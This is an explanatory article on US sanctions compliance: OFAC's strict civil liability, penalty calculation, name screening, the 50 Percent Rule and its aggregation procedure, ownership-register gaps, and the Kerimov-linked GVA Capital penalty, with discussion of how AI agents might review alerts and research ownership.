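# Can AI Agents Comply with Sanctions Law? Strict Liability and Unclear Ownership Rules

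## Sanctions liability and how screening works

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on trade and finance with particular countries, organisations and people, usually to press them to change their conduct or to keep money and goods from them. In the United States, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, administers and enforces most sanctions. Banks and many other businesses check their customers and payments against government lists and stop the dealings that the law forbids. For years, software has compared the names first, and people have then judged the results. Some firms now hand part of that judgment to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with little or no human direction, for example by searching company records and deciding on a payment. Delegating this judgment is difficult because a firm can owe a penalty for a forbidden payment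 even if it did not know the payment was forbidden.

### Blocked persons and who must act on them

Most current US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the President declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict dealings with those behind it. The main tool is blocking. Once a person is blocked (a "person" can also be a company), anyone in the United States who holds that person's property must freeze it, and nobody there may pay them, sell to them or otherwise deal with them without a licence from OFAC. The owner keeps legal title but cannot use the property. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), OFAC interprets "property" broadly enough to include future and contingent interests.

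OFAC publishes the names of blocked persons in the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. An entry typically gives a name and known aliases, and often a date of birth, nationality, address or passport number. The list also covers ships and aircraft. It changes constantly, so a firm that screens against last month's copy is using an outdated list. On September 10, 2026, for instance, OFAC updated the list in a round of measures against Iran, and on September 18 it removed the people it had listed under an Ethiopia order whose underlying emergency had expired (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

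Even an up-to-date sanctions list doesn't name every blocked party. Some governments are blocked without being listed. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule also blocks any company in which blocked persons together own half or more, whether or not the company is listed.

The duty to comply binds "US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the country. A foreign company that routes a forbidden payment through a New York bank can also be liable for causing the bank's violation. *OFAC's New Guide* (Galatalı, 2026) points out that it is often hard to tell whether a given US programme applies to a foreign business at all. The duty also extends beyond banks. In February 2026 IMG Academy, a boarding school and athletic training complex in Florida, agreed to pay $1.72 million for enrolling two students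 whose parents were on the SDN List, since a school that takes tuition fees is dealing with whoever pays them. K&L Gates' *Narco Traffickers in the Classroom and Whistleblowers at the Gate* (2026) describes the case, which arose under a separate statute on drug traffickers.

### Liability without fault

OFAC can impose a civil penalty by showing only that a prohibited dealing took place. It does not have to show that the firm knew who the other party was, or that a more careful firm would have found out. Lawyers call this strict liability. *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control*, the beginner's guide OFAC issued in June 2026, has a separate section on it.

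Criminal liability, unlike civil liability, requires a willful violation. Until September 2026, OFAC repeated much the same penalty provision across its sanctions programmes. CustomsMobile's *Penalties* reproduces the version from the terrorism programme. The civil clause covers any person who violates a prohibition, attempts or conspires to violate one, or causes a violation, and it does not mention knowledge or care. The criminal clause applies only to someone who acts "willfully", which in practice means that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department brings these cases and must prove them beyond reasonable doubt.

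One argument for strict liability is that a firm can investigate its own customer much more easily than OFAC can prove what the firm's staff knew. Another is that a rule that punished only knowledge would reward firms for not looking. The drawback is that no amount of care guarantees compliance, so a bank can run every check in the manual, find nothing, send the money and still break the law.

### How OFAC sets the penalty

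Fault does matter when OFAC decides how large a penalty to seek. The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025) raised the dollar figure from $368,136 in January 2025. It normally rises every year, but it did not change for 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that the government shutdown of late 2025 kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October price data needed for the adjustment, and that the White House budget office told agencies in April 2026 to keep the 2025 amounts.

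OFAC sets penalties up to the legal maximum using its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*, adopted in 2009 and amended since. It first considers whether the case was "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation, and whether the firm reported itself before the government found out. These two factors determine which of four starting amounts, called base penalties, applies. The figures in brackets show the base penalty for a single forbidden payment of $5,000.

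| | Firm disclosed the violation itself | Firm did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 ($2,500) | A scheduled amount, up to $377,700 ($10,000) |
| **Egregious** | Half the statutory maximum ($188,850) | The statutory maximum ($377,700) |

The scheduled amount rises in steps with the size of the payment: $1,000 for a payment under $1,000, then $10,000 for one under $10,000, and so on up to $377,700 for payments of $200,000 or more. For very large payments, the "twice the value" limb sets the amount in the bottom row, so the penalty for an egregious, undisclosed payment of $1 million starts at $2 million. The penalty for the same $5,000 transfer can start at $2,500 or at about 150 times that, depending mostly on what the firm knew and what it did afterwards.

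In deciding whether a case is egregious, OFAC gives most weight to whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it knew, or had reason to know, of the conduct. OFAC also looks at how far up the management this awareness reached. It considers the harm to the sanctions programme's aims and the firm's size and sophistication, and is less lenient with a large international bank than with a small shop.

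OFAC then adjusts the base penalty up or down using the same factors and others, including the quality of the firm's compliance programme at the time, what the firm did to fix the fault, and how fully it cooperated. It generally reduces the penalty by up to 25 percent for a first violation, and by 25 to 40 percent for substantial cooperation by a firm that did not voluntarily disclose the violation. OFAC can also close a case with a cautionary letter or no action. When it does seek money, the case usually ends in a settlement, which is why its notices refer to "apparent violations". The Guidelines use that term for both actual and possible violations, and a firm that settles one has not received a final finding that it broke the law.

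Under the definition of self-disclosure, a firm gets no credit for reporting itself if another institution has already had to report the same payment after blocking or rejecting it. Wire transfers often pass through several banks. If the first bank misses a blocked person and the second catches them, the first can lose credit for self-disclosure (the left-hand column of the table) before it notices its mistake.

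So a firm can be liable without being at fault, but the size of the penalty depends partly on fault. For a small payment, a firm that checked properly, missed something well hidden and reported the violation itself faces a small penalty, if OFAC imposes one at all. Public cases are also rare compared with the enormous number of payments that US banks handle. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) counted 14 published settlements and penalties in 2025 and five in 2026 by the time of writing. That is some reassurance for a careful firm, but the count leaves out cases that ended in private letters, and published settlements can be very large.

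Penalties grow with repetition because OFAC counts each violation separately. For a thousand undisclosed $5,000 payments to the same blocked person, the total penalty starts at $10 million in the mildest reading and $377.7 million in the harshest. A misconfigured program makes the same mistake every time, while a tired clerk makes scattered ones.

### The Sanctions Penalties Regulations of September 2026

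Until recently, each sanctions programme had its own nearly identical penalty provisions. On September 25, 2026, OFAC combined them in the new Sanctions Penalties Regulations (31 CFR part 505). A second rule, effective September 30, removed the old provisions. OFAC said it was eliminating more than 100 subparts in the Treasury notice that Newsroom America carried as *OFAC Overhauls Sanctions Rules, Expands Cuba and Iran Measures* (2026).

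The new part sets out the procedure for civil cases under IEEPA. OFAC sends a Pre-Penalty Notice, the firm has 30 days to respond, and OFAC then issues a Penalty Notice if it still believes that a violation occurred. The Penalty Notice is final, and a firm can contest it only in federal district court. Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026) describes these steps in an explanation that the blog had the AI model Claude write, a small example of the compliance work that models already do. Under the older Trading with the Enemy Act, which underlies the long-standing embargo on Cuba, a firm may ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge within 30 days of receiving the Penalty Notice, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

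The reorganisation changes almost nothing for a firm deciding on a payment. The maximum amounts and strict liability are unchanged, and the table and the factors remain in an appendix to part 501. Baker McKenzie describe the two rules as recording OFAC's existing practice. The main practical risk is that compliance manuals, and any AI agent working from them, may now cite provisions that no longer exist.

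### One payment through screening

Suppose a furniture importer in Ohio instructs its bank to wire $5,000 to a man in Dubai called Aleksandr Ivanov, and the SDN List has an entry for an Aleksander Ivanov. Both men are invented for this example, but situations like it are common.

Before the bank sends the money, software compares the names and places in the payment message with the list. It has to allow for different spellings, because the same Russian or Arabic name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and people who want to avoid the list misspell their names on purpose. The software therefore scores how similar two names are, and the bank sets the score that triggers an alert, which is a possible match that somebody has to check. Ivanov scores above that threshold, so the bank holds the payment until somebody has checked the match.

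A first reviewer opens the alert and compares the bank's other information with the list entry. If the listed man was born in 1958 and the payee's passport gives 1991, the reviewer can clear the alert, which means deciding that the payee is not the listed person, noting why, and letting the payment go. Reviewers clear most alerts because they are false matches, alerts on people who merely share some detail with a listed person. The opposite error, a missed match, lets a blocked person through. Lowering the threshold reduces missed matches because the bank catches more odd spellings, but it also stops many more innocent people.

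If the payment message gives no date of birth and the listed man also has a Dubai address, the first reviewer should escalate the case to someone more senior instead of guessing. The second reviewer has more time and authority, and can ask the importer or the receiving bank for a passport copy, search other records, or call OFAC's compliance hotline. The bank then has to do one of three things with the money.

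It can release the payment, if Ivanov is not the listed man and nothing else about the payment is forbidden.

If he is the listed man, the bank must block the payment. It moves the $5,000 into a frozen account, and the importer does not get the money back. OFAC compares the duty to a bouncing ball, saying that whoever catches it must stop it.

A bank must reject a payment if the law forbids the payment but no blocked person has an interest in it. OFAC gives the example of a transfer to someone in Iran who is not blocked. The bank refuses the instruction, and the customer keeps the money.

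Refusing a transaction, rather than freezing the money, is safe only before the firm holds anything. If a blocked person has an interest in money the firm already holds, sending it back is itself a forbidden dealing. Cautious people or software could therefore break the law by returning money whenever they are in doubt. Likewise, when a listed person applies for an account and encloses a first deposit, the bank must turn down the application and keep the deposit frozen.

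This is also why OFAC separates a question from an instruction. If a customer asks whether they can send money to Iran, the bank can explain that it would be illegal and has nothing to report. If the customer tells the bank to send the money, the bank must reject the transaction and report it. If the payee is blocked, the instruction requires the bank to freeze the funds. People seldom blur questions and instructions when talking to a bank clerk, but they might when typing half-formed requests to an AI agent that can prepare payments. The agent would have to recognise when the conversation became an instruction.

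A bank that blocks or rejects a payment must report it to OFAC through an online system within 10 business days, with copies of the payment instructions, invoices or other supporting papers. A bank that still holds blocked property on June 30 must also list it in an annual report by September 30. Banks don't file a report when they release a payment, so if the release was a mistake, the bank's own notes may be the only account of why it happened. Those notes matter for a long time because OFAC has ten years to bring a case.

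### Two different unknowns

To resolve the Ivanov alert, a reviewer had to determine whether the payee was the man on the list. Reviewers can usually answer such identity questions by comparing the details in the list entry with the payee's papers, and often need only one more document to settle the matter.

Suppose the importer instead sends the $5,000 to a company, Harbour Light Trading, also invented. The name resembles nothing on the SDN List, so the software raises no alert and no reviewer sees the payment. But if a listed person owns 60 percent of the company through two holding companies elsewhere, the company counts as blocked and the bank has violated the law by paying it. Better name matching does not help, because there is no name to match. Somebody has to decide to investigate, find out who owns the company, and check the owners against the list. In many countries ownership records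 are not public, and sometimes they are false.

Uncertainty about identity and uncertainty about ownership also lead to different errors. When it is unclear whether a name belongs to a sanctioned party, screening produces an alert, which is usually a false match. Unclear ownership produces no alert, so the result is missed matches. Better name matching can therefore reduce a bank's false matches without helping it find companies that sanctioned parties own.

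### Where AI agents enter, and who answers for them

Software has long scored names for possible matches, leaving people to review the alerts. AI agents are mainly used for that review. An agent can open an alert, pull the customer's file, search outside sources, compare dates and addresses, and write a reasoned recommendation. A person can approve each recommendation or, with more risk, the agent can clear obvious false matches itself and escalate the rest. Agents can also research who owns a company by reading registers and corporate filings in several languages, slow work that banks have mostly reserved for riskier customers. The move from recommending to deciding matters most, because an agent that can clear an alert can release a payment to a blocked person without anyone reviewing it.

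If that happens, the firm that used the agent is liable. The penalty provision applies to any "person" who violates a prohibition, and OFAC's regulations define a person as an individual or an entity, which software is not. The bank held the account and sent the wire, so the violation is the bank's, and the provision makes no exception for automated decisions. Strict liability makes this simpler than in most areas of law, where a court might have to decide whether the bank was negligent to trust the agent. A contract with the agent's supplier may let the bank recover some of the cost, but the bank remains liable. The supplier could conceivably face a separate claim for causing the violation, in addition to the one against the bank.

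The agent's conduct matters again when OFAC sets a penalty, because OFAC considers the bank's awareness and its compliance programme. On the programme, OFAC would presumably ask how the bank had tested the agent, which alerts the agent could clear alone, and whether anyone checked a sample of its decisions. Awareness is more awkward, because an agent might retrieve a filing that names a listed shareholder, give it too little weight and clear the payment. No human at the bank would have known about the shareholder, but the filing would be in the bank's logs, and OFAC could fairly argue that the bank had reason to know. An agent that reads more than a clerk would can catch more, but it also leaves a longer record of what the bank could have noticed.

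## Applying the 50 Percent Rule

To find out whether Harbour Light Trading is blocked, a bank needs to know who owns the company, who owns those owners, and how to add up their stakes. OFAC has explained how to add them up, and a short program can do it, but finding the stakes is much harder.

### From one blocked owner to several

OFAC issued the first version of the rule on February 14, 2008. Under its *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons*, a blocked person who owns at least half of a company, directly or indirectly, has an interest in everything the company owns. US persons must therefore freeze all of it. OFAC soon confirmed in its *Guidance on the Blocking of Property of Certain Persons* that the rule covered companies half-owned by Belneftekhim, the Belarusian state oil and chemicals concern it had listed in 2007.

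The 2008 wording referred to a single blocked owner. According to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*, OFAC had informally advised that a company was not blocked if two listed people each held 25 percent of it. OFAC reversed that position on August 13, 2014. Under its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), OFAC adds together the direct and indirect stakes of all blocked persons. The owners need not have any connection with each other, so one could be listed over terrorism and another over Russia.

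Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* (2014) points out that OFAC gave firms no transition period and no general permission to wind down existing business. A company with two listed 25 percent shareholders could therefore be a lawful customer on August 12 and a blocked one the next day, although its ownership had not changed. Owning exactly 50 percent also meets the threshold, so an equal joint venture with a listed partner is blocked even if that partner cannot outvote the other.

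### Control without ownership

OFAC explained the new rule in five FAQs, numbered 398 to 402. FAQ 398 deals with a listed person who runs a company but owns less than half of it. OFAC answers in *Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interest in Property are Blocked* (2017) that control alone does not block a company under the 50 Percent Rule. A company would not be automatically blocked even if a listed chairman held 49 percent of its shares and could choose the whole board.

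OFAC can still block a company that falls outside the 50 Percent Rule by adding it to the SDN List, and a few programmes, including the Cuban one, block a broader class of entities. British and EU sanctions have tests of control as well as ownership, so a deal that is legal in New York may be illegal in London. OFAC also urges caution when blocked persons hold a "significant" stake below 50 percent, but it gives no figure for "significant".

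FAQ 400 is easier to overlook. Under it, a US person may not sign a contract that the blocked chairman signs on his company's behalf, even if the company itself is not blocked. OFAC also told firms not to "process transactions" involving him, but the law firm Morgan Lewis noted that OFAC had not defined the phrase. An AI agent therefore has to check who is signing as well as who the shareholders are, or it could approve a forbidden contract.

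### The rule as a procedure

FAQ 399 covers adding stakes together, and FAQ 401 defines indirect ownership. A blocked person indirectly owns shares held through another company only if blocked persons own at least 50 percent of that other company. Together the two answers give a procedure:

1. Start with a set containing every listed person.
2. For each company outside the set, add up the percentages that members of the set hold in it directly.
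3. Put every company with a total of 50 percent or more into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds no company.

In symbols, let S₀ be the listed persons and let w(i, c) be the fraction of company c that holder i owns directly. Each pass then computes

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ { c : Σ w(i, c) ≥ 0.5, summing over every i in Sₖ }

No company leaves the set during the calculation, so the totals can only rise. The order in which the program checks companies doesn't affect the result, and the program always finishes after at most one pass per company plus a final pass that adds none. It also handles circular holdings, where two companies own shares in each other. A program that traced owners upwards without recording which companies it had already visited could loop forever on such holdings.

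The procedure never multiplies percentages down an ownership chain. Under the 2008 reasoning, if a blocked person owns half of company A, OFAC treats that person as having an interest in all of A's property. That property includes A's shares in other companies, so A's whole stake counts.

### Three ownership charts

OFAC works through five examples in FAQ 401. In the three below, X is a listed person and the arrows show who owns what.

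**Chart 1**

```
X --50%--> A --50%--> B
```

On the first pass, X's 50 percent stake in A adds A to the set. On the second, A's 50 percent stake in B adds B. Both companies are blocked, although X's share of B's value is only a quarter. In a chain of five 50 percent stakes, X would have about 3 percent of the last company's value, and that company would still be blocked.

**Chart 2**

```
X --50%--> A --25%--> C
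X --50%--> B --25%--> C
```

The first pass adds A and B. Each holds 25 percent of C, which makes 50, so the second pass adds C.

**Chart 3**

```
X --25%--> A --50%--> C
X --25%--> B --50%--> C
```

Here the first pass adds nothing, because X holds only 25 percent each of A and B. Neither company is blocked, so their stakes in C don't count, and C isn't blocked either. X's share of C's value is the same as in Chart 2.

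In another of OFAC's examples, X owns 50 percent of A but only 25 percent of B, and A and B each own 25 percent of C. Only A's stake counts, so C's total blocked ownership is 25 percent. If X bought another 25 percent of B, all of B's stake would count too, and C would become blocked.

Before OFAC published these examples, careful readers could get the calculation wrong. The lawyer Clif Burns worked through two cases in Export Law Blog's *That Depends on What the Definition of 50 Percent Is* (2009). In the first, a listed person owned 51 percent of a company that owned 51 percent of a bank's customer. Burns multiplied the two figures, got 26 percent, and concluded that the guidance appeared not to cover the customer. In the second, the listed person owned all of a company that held 40 percent of the customer, and 40 percent of another company that held the remaining 60 percent. Multiplying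 gave 40 plus 24, or 64 percent, so Burns thought the customer was blocked. Under FAQ 401, the customer is blocked in the first case but not in the second.

| Ownership | Share found by multiplying | Total under the rule | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart 1, company B | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| Chart 2, company C | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| Chart 3, company C | 25% | 0% | No |
| Burns, 51% of a 51% owner | 26% | 51% | Yes |
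| Burns, two shareholders | 64% | 40% | No |

A commenter who signed as "Ex-OFAC" objected to the 26 percent figure at the time, arguing that the test was whether the listed person could control each tier. Multiplying the percentages is the normal way to calculate an investor's economic share, so a programmer or a language model could easily do it here too. That would clear some blocked companies and stop some lawful ones. Firms can avoid this by having the agent collect the holdings and a short, tested program do the calculations.

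### How far a firm has to look

In FAQ 401, OFAC urges firms to do "appropriate due diligence" on ownership but does not say how many tiers to check. An older, more specific answer quoted by Burns says that OFAC expected banks to research the ownership of their own customers. OFAC did not expect an intermediary bank with no relationship to the sender or recipient of a wire to research parties that were not on the SDN List, and it said it would not pursue the bank for passing on a payment involving such parties. That assurance did not cover a bank that already had information giving it reason to know that a party to the transfer was blocked.

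The importer's bank in Ohio falls between these two positions. It is more than an intermediary because the importer is its customer, but Harbour Light is not. It would probably be reasonable for the bank to research large or unusual payees and process payments to the rest without research, though it would still be strictly liable if any payee turned out to be blocked.

### When a holder is unknown

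Suppose the bank does investigate and finds that blocked persons own 45 percent of Harbour Light. It identifies the owners of another 47 percent and concludes that none of them is blocked, but it cannot identify who owns the last 8 percent. Blocked persons could therefore own between 45 and 53 percent of the company. If they own at least 5 of the unidentified 8 points, the company is blocked.

A program can handle this by running the procedure twice, first treating every unidentified holder as unblocked and then treating every one as blocked. A company marked as blocked in the first run is blocked whoever the unknown holders are, and a company not marked as blocked in the second is not blocked under the rule. Companies marked as blocked only in the second run, like Harbour Light, remain undecided, and further calculation won't settle their status. If the known blocked stake in Harbour Light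 had been 41 percent, the total could not have exceeded 49 percent, and the bank could have stopped looking for the 8 percent holder, though OFAC's advice to be cautious would still apply.

Small gaps in ownership information can matter more when they are higher up the chart. For example, the uncertain company, with 45 percent known and 8 percent unknown, might be a holding company that owns 70 percent of Harbour Light, with no blocked person holding the other 30 percent. Harbour Light's blocked total would then be either 70 percent or zero, depending on who holds the unknown 8 percent of its parent. An agent that reports only that the parent is "about 45 percent blocked" leaves out the uncertainty that determines whether Harbour Light is blocked.

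### Ownership records in the United States and Europe

The 8 percent holder might appear in an official register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was supposed to create one in the United States. From January 2024, it required tens of millions of companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, for a database that was never open to the public. Court orders interrupted the reporting, and in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against US companies. In August 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported.

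Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the ownership disclosure rules that remain. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report their owners, but only the non-US ones, unless another exemption applies. Banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them. Since February 2026, however, they have had to ask only when a customer opens its first account, unless they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answer or their own risk procedures require another check. An agent working from a bank's files may therefore be using an ownership chart that is several years old.

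European Union countries have beneficial ownership registers, but access to them has narrowed. A 2018 law opened them to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that access as a breach of privacy and data protection rights. At least eight countries suspended public access immediately, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Fourteen kept their registers formally public, but often charged fees, checked users' identities or limited downloads to one record at a time.

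Under the EU's replacement rules, an applicant must show a "legitimate interest". The law presumes that journalists and anti-corruption groups have one, and so do people who may do business with the company, which could help a firm checking a new counterparty. Member states had until July 10, 2026 to put the detailed access rules into law. On September 25, the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 that had not reported doing so in full. In *Two months on*, Abbott Pugh (2026) checked all 18 in late November and found that only Austria had launched a new access system since the notices. Some of the others, including France and Luxembourg, already had a form of legitimate-interest access. Austrian authorities can take up to 12 working days to decide on an application, which may be quick enough for opening an account but not for making a same-day payment.

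Even full access to ownership registers would probably not identify the 8 percent holder. Transparency International EU gives the usual threshold for a beneficial owner as 25 percent of the shares or votes, unless the person controls the company by other means. OFAC adds small stakes together, but a register with this threshold leaves them out. If three listed people each owned 20 percent of a company, it would be blocked because their combined stake is 60 percent, yet the register might name none of them.

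Latvia went further and put data on all shareholders of public limited companies online, including the smallest, partly to help enforce sanctions. Seventeen minority shareholders challenged the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), issued on September 3, held that unconditional access was disproportionate even for that purpose. The judges objected in particular that anonymous users could download the data in bulk, the format most useful to screening software. They suggested that a less intrusive way to help enforce sanctions would be to limit access to people with a legitimate interest and disclose only the data of shareholders on sanctions lists. Such a register could reveal a person on a sanctions list who held 8 percent of a company under their own name.

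Records also go out of date. The EU is introducing a new format for register entries, but it will not apply immediately to older ones, according to *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports* (Boffa, 2026). On December 2, 2026, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority published guidelines on monitoring customers. According to *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026), the guidelines repeatedly call for firms to track changes of ownership. US banks, by contrast, may now check less often.

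### Nominees and trusts

A complete and current register can still be wrong about who owns a company. A nominee is someone who holds shares in their own name on behalf of another person. If a listed man's driver is the registered holder of 60 percent of Harbour Light, the program will find the driver's name on no list and count zero, which is the wrong answer even though the arithmetic is correct. Running the procedure twice doesn't help, because nothing in the register marks the driver as an unknown owner. A human investigator, or an agent with enough context, might ask how a driver came to own most of a trading company.

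Another country's records sometimes reveal a company's real owner. In 2018, Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. An agent could run such searches more often than a clerk if it had access to the registers.

The procedure requires a number for w(i, c), but a trust deed may not contain one. A trustee holds the legal title to the property, the beneficiaries receive the benefit, and the trust issues no shares. In some trusts, the trustee decides each year which family members get money and how much. If one of four possible beneficiaries is listed, it is unclear whether he owns a quarter of the trust's company, all of it or none.

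The agent would be inventing a fact if it assigned 25 percent to each beneficiary. Contingent interests count as property, so US persons may have to freeze a listed beneficiary's interest even if that beneficiary holds no definite share. The agent should instead record the stake as unresolved and pass on the trust documents. OFAC addressed such arrangements again in a 2026 advisory on sham transactions, which are transfers on paper that leave a blocked person's interest in place.

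### Sales around the date of a listing

Ownership also changes, and owners who expect sanctions have a reason to reduce their stakes. Suppose X owns 60 percent of Harbour Light and sells 15 percentage points to a business partner a week before OFAC lists X. The register then shows X with 45 percent, and the program reports that the company is not blocked. That result is correct only if the sale was real. A reviewer would want to know whether the partner paid a plausible price, where the money came from, and who has received the dividends since.

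Under FAQ 402, a sale after a listing can bring blocked owners' stake in a company below 50 percent and so unblock the company, but only if the sale takes place entirely outside US jurisdiction and involves no US person. OFAC expects firms to check that the sale happened and was not a sham.

Property that a US person has already frozen stays frozen even if the blocked owner later sells down to less than 50 percent. Suppose OFAC lists X on March 1, when he owns 60 percent of a company, and a New York bank freezes $2 million of the company's money the next day. On June 1, X genuinely sells a 20 percent stake to an unlisted buyer abroad, leaving him with 40 percent. If no other blocked person owns a stake, the company is no longer blocked, and the bank may handle a new payment from it on June 2, with caution. The bank still may not release the $2 million unless OFAC issues a licence or takes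 X off the list.

If several blocked owners together held the 50 percent, OFAC can also free the money by delisting enough of them to bring the share held by blocked owners below the threshold. The owners can't free the money by selling their stakes. An agent therefore needs to know when each stake changed hands, when the bank received each sum, and why the share held by blocked owners fell.

### The Commerce Department's suspended rule

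On September 29, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the Affiliates Rule, which applied a similar ownership test to export controls (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). BIS keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters may not supply with specified US goods and technology without a licence, and a separate list of military end users. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* describes an earlier loophole that let foreign companies get round the restrictions by buying through unlisted affiliates. The rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties, alone or together.

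The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year and China agreed to suspend the rare earth export controls it had announced in October, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The US suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but that day BIS extended it through January 10, 2027. BIS said in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that it had not yet considered the public comments on the rule and would do so in later rulemaking. China likewise extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

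As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is suspended but not repealed. If an Entity List firm owns half of an unlisted company, an exporter does not need a licence under the rule to ship to that company this month, but may need one for a delivery in February. An agent that approves the order today should schedule another check before the goods leave.

Software that applies both departments' rules also has to keep their lists separate. If the rule returned, half-ownership by an Entity List firm would restrict what an exporter could sell to the company, but it would not make the company a blocked person. A bank that froze the company's money for that reason would be freezing a lawful customer's funds.

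## The Kerimov investments: liability below the ownership threshold

The 50 Percent Rule depends on ownership percentages, which a family trust may not have. OFAC has dealt with this problem in several cases about money that came from Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire who sits in the upper house of Russia's parliament. OFAC put Kerimov on the SDN List on April 6, 2018, as a Russian government official. It pursued the people managing the money even though, on paper, Kerimov did not own half of the companies involved and lawyers had advised the managers that they did not have to freeze the money.

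### The Heritage Trust notice

On June 30, 2022, the Treasury announced that OFAC had blocked Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust with more than $1 billion in assets. According to Axios' *U.S. blocks $1B in Delaware trust tied to Russian oligarch* (2022), the Treasury said the trust was formed in July 2017 to hold and manage Kerimov's American assets. Hansler's *Treasury blocks $1 billion in Delaware trust tied to Russian oligarch* quotes the legal reasoning that Kerimov had kept a property interest after his listing, which "results in Heritage Trust being blocked". The Treasury gave no percentage for that interest. On this reasoning, the trust had been blocked since April 2018, so people had been dealing in blocked property for four years before OFAC announced it.

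Accounts conflict on what interest Kerimov had in the trust. TURBOFAC's *US Treasury Blocks Over $1 Billion in Suleiman Kerimov Trust*, an entry in a sanctions research database, cites Bloomberg's reporting that his mother was the grantor, the person who formally sets up a trust. She could pay any descendant the trust's terms did not expressly bar, and they did not bar Kerimov. If so, he had a contingent interest with no percentage attached.

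The grantor, Kuncha Kerimova, sued OFAC in July 2025, disputing its account. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025) reports her claim that the trust agreement names Kerimov as a prohibited person who can't receive any assets. She also says the trust's managers were using an OFAC licence to move the assets to a foundation in Liechtenstein when the notice arrived. OFAC describes the same plan as the imminent flight of the whole trust from the United States.

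Kerimova also complains that she has no way to contest the decision. OFAC announced that Heritage Trust was blocked but did not add it to the SDN List, and OFAC's removal procedure covers only listed parties. Screening software that loads only the SDN List would also have missed the trust, even after the announcement.

The trust owned companies, and the companies held the investments:

```
Kerimov (source of the money)
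   |
Heritage Trust, Delaware
   |
Definition Services, British Virgin Islands ----> IPI's data centre fund
   |
Prosperity Investments, Guernsey ----> GVA's investment company
```

If Heritage Trust counts as blocked, the 50 Percent Rule blocks Definition and Prosperity. Otherwise, their total blocked ownership is zero. The calculation is simple, but its result depends on whether the trust is included in the set of blocked persons at the start. *Guernsey-based Prosperity Investments, LP, linked to OFAC $216 million fine*, a commentary by the compliance consultancy Comsure, states bluntly that the 50 percent test is for companies, while any interest of a blocked person blocks an entire trust.

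### GVA Capital

GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, knew where its money came from. In its penalty release of June 12, 2025, OFAC (2025) says GVA's senior managers twice visited Kerimov's estate in France in the summer of 2016. On the second visit, they travelled on his private plane and spent several days showing him prototypes from a US company they wanted him to back. Kerimov agreed to invest, and GVA settled the details with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on requests from "the Investor", which GVA understood to mean Kerimov. In September, GVA received $20 million from Prosperity.

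After OFAC listed Kerimov, GVA asked for a legal opinion. The lawyers concluded on May 15, 2018, that Prosperity was not blocked, because no listed person nominally owned half of it. They also warned GVA that any sale or transfer of the shares must not involve Kerimov, directly or indirectly.

GVA dealt with the investment, or tried to, four times over the next three years. In December 2018 it signed an agreement that moved Prosperity's stake, then worth $18.5 million, to Definition. It tried to sell the stake for $20 million in 2019, and to sell it together with two other investments for $50 million in 2020. In 2021 it prepared to distribute the US company's shares, and OFAC put the value of that step to Kerimov at $18.5 million or more. For the 2019 sale, GVA needed approval from the trust's US fiduciary, the person legally responsible for managing the trust, but it sent the terms to Gadzhiev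 for comment first.

OFAC rejected the lawyers' conclusion because its investigators found that Kerimov had an interest in Prosperity through Heritage Trust. But OFAC accepted the lawyers' warning and held it against GVA, which had kept consulting a man it knew to be Kerimov's representative. OFAC found the violations wilful and the case egregious, and GVA had not reported itself, so the base penalty was the statutory maximum. The four dealings totalled $107 million, and OFAC assessed twice that amount for them, $214 million. It did not reduce the penalty for GVA's clean record.

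The remaining $1,988,868, less than 1 percent of the $215,988,868 total, was for failing to comply fully with a subpoena. GVA produced about 173 documents and certified in October 2021 that its response was complete. Two years later, after OFAC had sent a Pre-Penalty Notice, GVA produced about 1,300 more. OFAC counted the 28 months of non-compliance as 28 violations, at $71,031 each.

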